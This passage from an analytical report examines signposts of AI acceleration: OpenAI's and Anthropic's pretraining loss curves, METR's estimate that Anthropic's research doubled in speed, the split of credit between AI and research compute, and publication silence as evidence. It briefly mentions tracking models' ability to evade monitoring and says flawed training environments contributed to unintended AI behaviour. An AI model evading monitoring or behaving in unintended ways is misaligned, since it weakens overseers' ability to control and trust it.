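Some of the sevenfold change may also come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and so tends to produce fewer tokens. If it splits the same code into 5% fewer, a model that predicts the code equally well has a loss about 5% higher, because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens. A real improvement from 0.904 to 0.86 would then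 not show up in the figures. Adding that improvement to the years before the break would raise the earlier rate to roughly 0.036 a year, making the later rate about four times as fast instead of seven. The tokenizer changed in 2024, though, so it can't have caused a break in 2026. The researcher Toby Ord worries more broadly that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it used a small amount of held-out data.

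If the break is real, the strongest case against a new breakthrough as its cause comes from a LessWrong user called gw. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime for several larger runs. gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is long enough for one of the largest runs, since outsiders usually estimate that these take three or four months. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

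On this explanation, the break is partly a catch-up. Many ordinary improvements that reach the product at the same moment can look like one large improvement. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, makes a similar point about capability scores. nostalgebraist argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic had a speed-up of about the same size in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from the same step to large-scale reinforcement learning, taken a year later. A break in one company's curve may therefore reflect that company's history more than the arrival of a new idea.

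Better data is another possible explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each year, and trained small models on the combinations. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that new methods may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible. Their result doesn't explain OpenAI's break, but it makes it risky to assume that a fall in loss comes from algorithms. Ord's related point about OpenAI's test is that recent models train on more code, so they should get better at predicting code even if they improve less elsewhere.

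It is also hard to work out how much extra compute would produce the fall, because nobody knows the floor, which is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because some code, such as an arbitrary name, is unpredictable. In the Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to compute to the power of 0.15, if the developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data. If the same exponents apply to OpenAI's code, going from 0.90 to 0.70 takes about 5 times as much compute with a floor of zero, 28 times as much with a floor of 0.4, and about 1,300 times as much with a floor of 0.6. Depending on the floor, the same drop in loss could come from one slightly larger run or be far out of reach without a new method.

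More data from OpenAI could narrow this down. Raschka, for example, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Loss plotted against training compute shows no break |
| More code in the training data | Loss fell much less on ordinary prose |
| A backlog of older ideas | The curve flattens within a model or two |
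| A new training method | With equal data and compute, the new method gives a much lower loss than the old one |

These explanations can all be partly true. Brockman's description is the most direct public evidence, and it supports the backlog explanation. The internal model's lower loss shows that the fall hadn't stopped by November, which would be expected from either a new method or gw's series of larger runs. The break is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining sped up, but only weak evidence of an algorithmic breakthrough.

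### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which starts with Claude 1 in 2023. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the curve ends with three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model's loss is sharply lower, and its capability score is well above that of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

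Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but gave three reasons why loss would make a poor limit by itself. The most important for a signpost is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The figures below are from oaoage.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
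| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at the same pretraining loss because of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o because of better pretraining, but still 12 points lower than o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same effect on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses.

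Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his view that avoiding a limit this way would cost almost nothing. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended AI behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practise tasks, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

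Alongside loss, he would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### How much progress loss leaves out

The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is one striking case. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress happens outside pretraining more generally. The study used 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Because their base models are public, Ivanov could measure each one's loss directly, on texts written after the models' training data ended. He then fitted a formula of the form

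capability = a + b × loss + c × release date

Ivanov estimates that capability among models with the same pretraining loss rises by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval: 35% to 75%). If that applied to the leading companies, someone who watched only loss would miss about half of the progress, and a cap on loss could slow AI progress by at most about half.

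Ivanov is unsure how well this carries over to closed models, particularly under a cap, when companies would put more effort into everything else. All 19 models are reasoning models, so the estimate also doesn't cover the step from ordinary models to reasoning models, during which OpenAI's loss hardly moved. On the other hand, c could overstate the gains from better methods after pretraining, because it includes every gain that doesn't show up in loss, including any from distillation.

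Ivanov's study answers part of Ord's criticism. Ivanov calculated losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the result was about the same with each. But each collection combined three datasets, and losses on single datasets didn't always agree as closely. OpenAI's curve uses a small sample from a single codebase, so its test is more likely to be unrepresentative.

### Comparing one company with another

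Loss per token depends on the size of the tokens. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss (the sum of the negative logarithms) of 1,260. If the first model's tokenizer splits the document into 1,400 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the second model's tokenizer splits it into 1,800, its loss per token is 0.70, which is at the edge of Pachocki's window even though the model is no better.

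Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that the adjustment wouldn't be hard. But OpenAI and Anthropic would still each measure loss on their own code, so Kaplan holds that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Even comparing slopes needs care, because in the example the second company's loss would fall only 78% as fast as the first's for the same improvement. Comparing each company's slope with its own earlier slope is safer, as long as the company has kept the same tokenizer and test.

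A shared test would be better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think an independent organisation could make one fairly easily. The test's texts would have to stay secret so that no company could train on them.

Differences in training data are harder to remove. Patel and Han compared their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss, because a model trained on text resembling the test has an advantage in loss. Ivanov's results suggest that the problem is manageable when the test is broad, but a broad average might hide an advance that mainly helps with one kind of text.

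### Why a poor limit can still be a good signpost

Many objections to Pachocki's proposal apply only if low loss is penalized. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch a trick that crude, but subtler ones might be hard even to define as cheating. Without a penalty, a company has much less reason to inflate its model's loss. It might want to look better than it is, but it is hard to lower loss on text the model has never seen without improving the model's predictions.

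The need for other limits also matters less, because an observer can use loss to track improvements in pretraining and another measure to track gains from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz reports that Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, thinks loss is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency are a large part of the recent acceleration. Those gains show up in loss as soon as a company uses them in a training run.

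A limit on how low pretraining loss may go could make loss less useful as a signpost. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them in their largest models, and that progress could then be very fast if there were a leak or the limit were abandoned. Until then, published losses would stay just above the limit, and the new methods would show up only in smaller experiments. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, but would prefer it to also restrict research on better pretraining methods.

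A large fall in loss is hard to dismiss as hype, and February 2026 was probably a real acceleration. It may still prove a false alarm for anyone looking for a new algorithm, because loss also falls when a company fixes its old problems or buys more chips. The developer can immediately remove much of this ambiguity by plotting loss against training compute.

Outsiders saw nothing until November, nine months after the break. Anyone with access to OpenAI's results could have noticed Spud's low loss when its pretraining ended, but one model would not have been enough to distinguish a single jump from a faster trend. The unreleased models at the ends of both curves were more useful to the public because they gave warning of abilities that nobody outside could yet test. Anthropic's August model had been unreleased for at least three months when Kaplan published the curve.

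Both companies published voluntarily, though they had a reason not to. Pachocki wrote that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic cited the same concern to justify its redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and those redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A company that had just made a breakthrough in pretraining would have an even stronger reason to keep its latest loss secret. If companies committed to publishing the figures on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, a missing figure would be a reason to ask questions.

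## The speed of research inside AI companies

A better training method usually takes many experiments to find, and most of them fail. A company can therefore start finding improvements faster before it finds a large one. Suppose one experiment in 1,000 leads to a breakthrough. A company that runs 500 experiments a year can expect a breakthrough every two years. If it increases that to 2,000 a year, the expected wait falls to six months, and its managers can see the faster pace before the breakthrough arrives.

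A rate is also easier to measure than a rare event, because a company finds many small improvements for each large one. But the example holds only if the company chooses its extra experiments as carefully as it chose the old ones. If most of the extra ones are variations on known ideas, small gains will add up faster, but the next breakthrough won't come any sooner.

### How AI could speed up research on the same chips

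Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how AI systems that do research might speed up algorithmic progress without larger training runs. If AI could do all of a researcher's job, a company could soon run far more AI researchers than it has leading human ones. They would look for better model designs, training methods and data. Methods that reduced the compute needed to run a model would let the same chips run more AI researchers. More efficient training would produce a more capable successor from a run of the same size. Both would speed up the next round of research.

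But diminishing returns slow progress, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Forethought compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that efficiency has probably grown faster. If so, each round of improvements could more than make up for the next round being harder. Experiments would still need chips, and each new model could take months to train. Forethought expects these obstacles to slow the process but not necessarily stop it, since efficiency gains also mean that experiments and training runs need less compute.

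Even without a breakthrough, ordinary improvements would make compute thresholds out of date if they arrived faster and faster. Forethought therefore recommends monitoring research progress inside companies and testing the strongest models they use internally.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, from November 5, 2026, is the most detailed outside look at a company's research speed. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). It does accept free use of the companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews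 and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

METR's main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny lists METR's two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

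Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Most benchmark tasks have clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller on messier work.

Unreleased models were an important part of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise steady pace. The internal models make that reading hard to defend. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9 times. The result surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

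The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors had more influence in late 2025. As with the break in OpenAI's loss curve, a faster rise in scores isn't enough to identify the cause, and outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Publishing that evidence in full might not settle the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

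Anthropic's public and private statements also differed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI was significantly speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of 2. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher than 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator who had read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect that they might have crossed it.

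### How much of the speed-up came from chips

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% gives AI credit for work done by extra chips. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, but the tests need research compute, meaning the compute a company spends on experiments. Karthik Tadepalli borrows an equation from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

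Labour here includes work by people and AI. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 (2^0.55) times as fast. Doubling research compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast.

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They have more ideas to test, so extra research compute becomes more valuable. If the price of compute stays constant, the company does best by multiplying its research compute by K as well. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that gain comes from AI and 45% from compute. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

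For a 1.9-fold acceleration, the numbers work out as follows:

1. AI and research compute together account for 1.9^0.8, or 1.67-fold.
2. AI therefore makes researchers 1.67 times as productive, which speeds up progress by 1.67^0.55, or 1.33-fold.
3. The company also expands research compute 1.67-fold, which adds 1.67^0.45, or 1.26-fold.
4. Other causes supply the remaining 1.14-fold.

Without the extra research compute, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast as before instead of 1.9.

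Someone who tracks only single training runs could miss all of that extra compute. Suppose the company used to run 1,000 experiments a year at 10^23 FLOP each, and its largest training run took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If it now runs 1,670 experiments of the same size, its research compute has grown from 10^26 to 1.67 × 10^26 FLOP, but each experiment is still a hundredth of the EU's threshold and the largest run hasn't changed. Epoch AI points out that tracking single runs also misses the compute companies use to generate synthetic data and to train models they never release. An observer who knew how a company divided its chips could see research compute growing, so compute tracking could detect this part of the acceleration.

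METR found that training compute wasn't the cause, but this doesn't rule out research compute. Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli's account. One Anthropic employee said that people could "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked, and another said that ideas and compute were the only remaining bottlenecks.

Anthropic also had the money to expand. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In the equation, a fourfold rise in research compute would make progress 1.87 times as fast without any help from AI. That overstates compute's contribution, because the spending includes serving customers and was already growing quickly when capability was rising at the old rate. Some of the growth in research compute was probably needed just to maintain that rate as improvements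 got harder to find.

The weakest assumption in Tadepalli's argument is that the price of compute is constant, which Tadepalli concedes is probably wrong. A company has to buy scarce chips for its experiments or take them from training and customers. The table shows how the same equation divides the credit if each doubling of research compute makes further compute more expensive.

| Cost of further compute after each doubling | Due to AI | Due to research compute | Other causes |
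|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| 15% higher | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2.5 times as high | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| No more compute at any price | 80% | 0% | 20% |

A 15% rise is enough to bring AI's share back to half, so the claim that AI explains less than half of the acceleration is fragile. The broader claim that research compute explains a substantial share is more robust, since it holds unless the cost of compute rises very steeply or the company is slow to expand it. Slowness alone would match the third row only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe of a company that constantly argues over how to allocate its chips.

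METR may have counted the extra chips as part of AI's effect because the chips would have been less useful without AI. That is reasonable for predicting what would happen if the AI tools disappeared, since the company would also lose most of the benefit of the extra chips. But it is misleading for predicting the effect of a cap on research compute, which would be a much more effective policy if Tadepalli is right.

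### Measuring output and measuring insight

Faster research could mean that a company tests more ideas or that it has better ones. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks paradigm shifts such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress between them is incremental work of the kind Claude now does well. Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce a model with the judgement to make such a leap. Most available measures capture the incremental work.

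| Measure | What it reflects | What could raise it without better ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Output | Code that adds little to the research |
| Share of research led by AI | Mostly output, some insight | New tasks that staff would never have bothered with |
| Staff surveys | Staff's impression of both | Enthusiasm for new tools |
| Experiments per researcher | Output | Tests of weaker ideas |
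| Efficiency gain per quarter | The results of insight | Better data or larger training runs |

AI already writes over 90% of the code at Anthropic, so that share can't rise much further, but the amount of code per engineer can. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A METR note of July 2026 adds that some of the code may contribute nothing to research. Its author guesses that a company's overall research would run twice as fast once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's equation gives the same answer if research compute stays fixed, since 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2.

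The share of research led by AI seems closer to a measure of insight, because leading a project includes deciding what to try. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this share as a public measure, along with measures of AI agent oversight and compute allocation. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

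A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argues that figures for AI's share of a company's work are nearly useless because AI changes which work the company does. If staff run 100 experiments and AI starts running another 300 that nobody would have bothered with, AI's share goes from zero to 75%, even though the company may have learned very little from the extra 300.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests it is better to ask how much faster staff would have to work, without any AI, for the company to be equally well off. A fourfold speed-up would mean that the company would do as well with its AI as with staff who had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's gain was that large. The question covers insight as well as output, but people have to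 imagine a hypothetical company to answer it.

Surveys have a similar problem. In METR's survey of May 2026, the median respondent reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt that the gains are so large. AI companies' own surveys can be worse. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators.

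An experiment can measure how much AI speeds up research without relying on people's impressions. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants one of two Claude models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A company could repeat the test with each new model and get comparable figures. But this was a pilot with a single task chosen by the organisers, so it didn't test whether the models help people decide what to work on, which is the part of research that depends most on insight.

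A count of experiments should be reported with their success rate. A researcher who goes from 10 experiments a month to 40 but still gets only one useful result a month isn't learning any faster. If useful results also quadruple, the company has better evidence that it is getting closer to a large advance.

The efficiency gain per quarter directly measures the results of research. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it grows about 1.32-fold each quarter. If that pace doubled on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would grow ninefold a year, or about 1.73-fold a quarter. A company that retrained models with its old methods for comparison could see such a change within two or three quarters. Outsiders' estimates of efficiency are too uncertain to show it that quickly. The company would still need a breakdown of where the gain came from to tell one great idea from many modest ones.

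### Milestones that would change researchers' minds

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked what evidence would change the researchers' views about AI taking over AI research. The sample isn't representative, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

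Coding ability was the most common milestone, mentioned in eight interviews. One professor suggested 10,000 lines of generated code without an error. Several people pointed to METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete, and one wanted to know when it would reach 40 hours. "Existence proofs", such as an AI that discovers a new algorithm or trains a model by itself, came up in five interviews. A large rise in researchers' productivity came up in three, and one participant specified a tenfold rise.

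AI has since made far more progress on the coding milestones than on the productivity one. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, yet METR estimates the company's acceleration at about twofold. Fifteen of the interviewees distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas, and they often expected the second to be harder. Two thought that generating ideas would be easy and that the main difficulty would be telling good ones from bad. If they are right, a better milestone would be an AI that can predict which of a company's proposed experiments will work. The company could test this by recording the AI's predictions before running the experiments.

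Two participants said a different kind of milestone would be companies keeping their best models for themselves. Field and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 participants thought companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer to the narrower question of whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release and six thought it would depend on the circumstances.

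The most common reason for holding back a model was that releasing it would also help competitors. Another was that chips serving customers can't run experiments. One former employee of a leading AI company suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. But companies need revenue and have to show investors growth, so holding back a good model is expensive.

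Using delayed releases as a signpost would cause many false alarms, because companies also delay models for safety testing or for lack of chips. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and other improvements before it released GPT-4. A company can also hide a delay by selling a smaller model distilled from the one it keeps. The capability gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one would be more informative, especially if it kept growing, but outsiders can calculate it only when the company shares its internal scores.

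## Published research and sudden silence

Anyone can read published papers, unlike a company's internal scores, so outsiders can learn about a new method years before it matters. Predicting which methods will matter is much harder, because an important paper usually looks like many others from the same month.

### From first paper to general use

Attention lets a language model weigh the other words in a text by their relevance to the current one. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced it in September 2014 as an addition to a translation program that read text one word at a time. In June 2017 a team mostly from Google published the transformer, which kept attention and dropped the word-by-word reading. Their evidence came mainly from translation, where the transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German score by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale after three and a half days of training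 on eight chips. The results showed that it translated better with less compute, but not that it would keep improving with thousands of times more. Language researchers adopted the transformer widely after Google released BERT, a language model built on it, in October 2018.

Mixture of experts took far longer to spread. Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton published the idea in 1991, with several small networks that specialise and another that decides how much to rely on each. In January 2017 a Google team built language models this way with up to 137 billion parameters, only a small share of which were used for any one token. Few open models used the design until the French company Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023. DeepSeek V3, released a year later, also used it.

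In 2017, Salesforce researchers trained a model to write database queries by running each query and rewarding the model if the result was right. This was an early use of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale to make o1, but kept its method secret. DeepSeek published its own method with R1 in January 2025.

| Method | Early paper | Strong result at large scale | General use (approximate) |
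|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2014 | 2017 | Late 2018 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | 2024 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 2017 | 2024 | 2025 |

Someone who kept a list of promising methods could have had all three on it years early. But these three were picked in hindsight because they succeeded, and the list would also have contained many failures. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published four months after the transformer, attracted a lot of interest but have had little practical use. The first strong large-scale result from an idea already on the list is a better trigger than a new paper. In these three cases, that result came between a few months and seven years before general use.

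### Counting papers

The number of papers on a topic used to be a reasonable measure of how much work was going into it, but it is now weak evidence because AI has made papers much easier to write. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. These figures cover physics, mathematics and other fields as well as AI, so a topic whose output doubles in two years is now about average.

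On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. October's total still rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If everyone kept to the limit, at least 21,000 people submitted papers that month. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person submitting, so members of a large team can take turns submitting. The cap makes later counts harder to compare with earlier ones, because a fall in papers on a topic might only mean that its busiest authors had reached their limit.

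A topic's share of all submissions is a better measure, since a general rise in submissions doesn't change it. It still isn't a very good one, because AI tools speed up some kinds of research more than others, so shares can shift without any discovery.

Citations come later and mostly measure interest. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Gervais (2026) examined popular research on converting trained models to linear attention, a substitute for ordinary attention that takes less compute. A much simpler method, in which the model attends only to the most recent tokens and a few from the start, did as well or better without extra training. On long texts it scored 2 to 10 times as high. Gervais argues that researchers had not properly compared linear attention with simple alternatives, despite the interest in it.

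Independent replication is stronger evidence because it can catch errors and lucky results. Adoption in a large open model is stronger still, because the developer has risked an expensive training run on the method and outsiders can inspect the result. Mixtral and DeepSeek V3 were better evidence for mixture of experts than citations were. But adoption comes late, often after closed models already use the method.

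### When silence is evidence

A sudden lack of papers can also be a signpost. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, according to the Nuclear Museum. Two years later, while serving in the Red Army, Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He correctly concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research.

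The inference was sound partly because nuclear fission was a small field, so an expert could tell which names were missing. Its researchers also regularly published their work. As late as February 1941, Maslov could argue for military work on atomic energy from numerous recent papers, most of them foreign (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Ordinary explanations also fitted badly. The journals were still appearing, so the war had not simply stopped publication. Many physicists had moved to radar, but that would have reduced papers on other subjects too.

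Another silence was weaker evidence. The lack of an American response to the Soviet discovery of spontaneous fission reportedly helped convince the Soviets that an American bomb was under way. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, suggests a simpler reason for the silence, Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler.

Flyorov's letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American effort shortly after June 1941. Meer's *The development of the Soviet atomic bomb* dates Stalin's decision to start a small project to December 1942. An archive's summary of a letter by Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, attributes that decision to both intelligence reports and pressure from Soviet scientists. The missing papers supported what spies had already reported, but did not show how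 the weapon would work or when it would be ready.

A rough calculation shows how much each condition matters. Suppose a research group publishes an average of two papers a month on a topic, at random times. By chance, it would publish nothing for three months only 0.25% of the time (e^−6). If secret work always stops publication, a three-month silence multiplies the odds of secret work by about 400. Changing the conditions weakens this evidence:

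- **Little habit of publishing:** If the group averages only one paper every six months, a three-month gap happens by chance 61% of the time. The silence multiplies the odds by only 1.6.
- **Other explanations:** If there is a 20% chance that the group would have stopped for an ordinary reason, such as a change of policy, the factor falls from 400 to about 5.
- **A large field:** An observer who watches 1,000 such groups should expect two or three to go quiet by chance every quarter.

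Leading AI companies meet these conditions poorly. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, training data and training method. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. If a company already publishes almost nothing about how it trains its best models, outsiders won't notice when it withholds a new breakthrough.

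AI researchers may also stop publishing on a topic for many ordinary reasons, including competition, legal advice and being too busy with a product launch. They may also have lost interest. Papers on LSTM language models, for example, became rare because transformers had overtaken them. And AI is so large a field that nobody can know all of it as well as Flyorov knew fission.

Silence would mean more from a developer that routinely explains its methods, as DeepSeek has, or from a university group that stopped publishing on one narrow topic but not on others. Analysts would then check whether the authors had changed jobs. Even a convincing silence would show only that someone had a reason for secrecy, perhaps just a modest commercial advantage.

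### Two claims from 2026

In August 2026 the AI company Pathway published BDH-CQ, a small model that reasons without writing out its steps. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, its makers say it points to a "post-transformer" era and costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) report in *BDH-CQ* that the 150-million-parameter model solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles at $0.0007 each. It reads a new puzzle's examples into a temporary memory and then works on the answer. This is an advance on HRM, which had to train on a puzzle's examples before attempting it.

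Testers from New York University and the AI group Bielik obtained the same 29.5% from the running system. However, they co-wrote the paper and tested the model without seeing its weights. Outsiders can't rebuild the model from the paper because Pathway keeps the exact update rules and training recipe secret.

Other tests gave mixed results. On a related set of puzzles called ConceptARC, the model solved 95 of 160 with the puzzles' original names and 96 with meaningless labels, so it probably wasn't recognising puzzles by name. But Pathway had included ConceptARC data in training, so the score is poor evidence that the model learned something new. The researchers also generated fresh puzzles after training. Given examples of sorting two to four bars, the model sorted five bars almost perfectly, but got only 1 of 24 answers right with eight bars.

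The cost advantage is less certain than the score. Engdahl and colleagues calculated that BDH-CQ was 57 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on its lowest setting, or 11 times cheaper after OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. Both figures compare Pathway's hardware cost with the price OpenAI charges customers. The paper also lists a cost of $0.00265 a puzzle for the same 29.5% score, almost four times the cost used in those comparisons. At that cost, BDH-CQ is about three times cheaper than Luna at its reduced price, and Luna scored 34.2% and can do much more than solve puzzles.

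Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. The Miami startup Subquadratic selects only the relevant tokens, and says the work then grows in proportion to length. Its *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (June 2026) reports that attention takes 64.5 times less compute than usual at one million tokens. The company also reports that the model can find a single fact in 12 million tokens 98% of the time.

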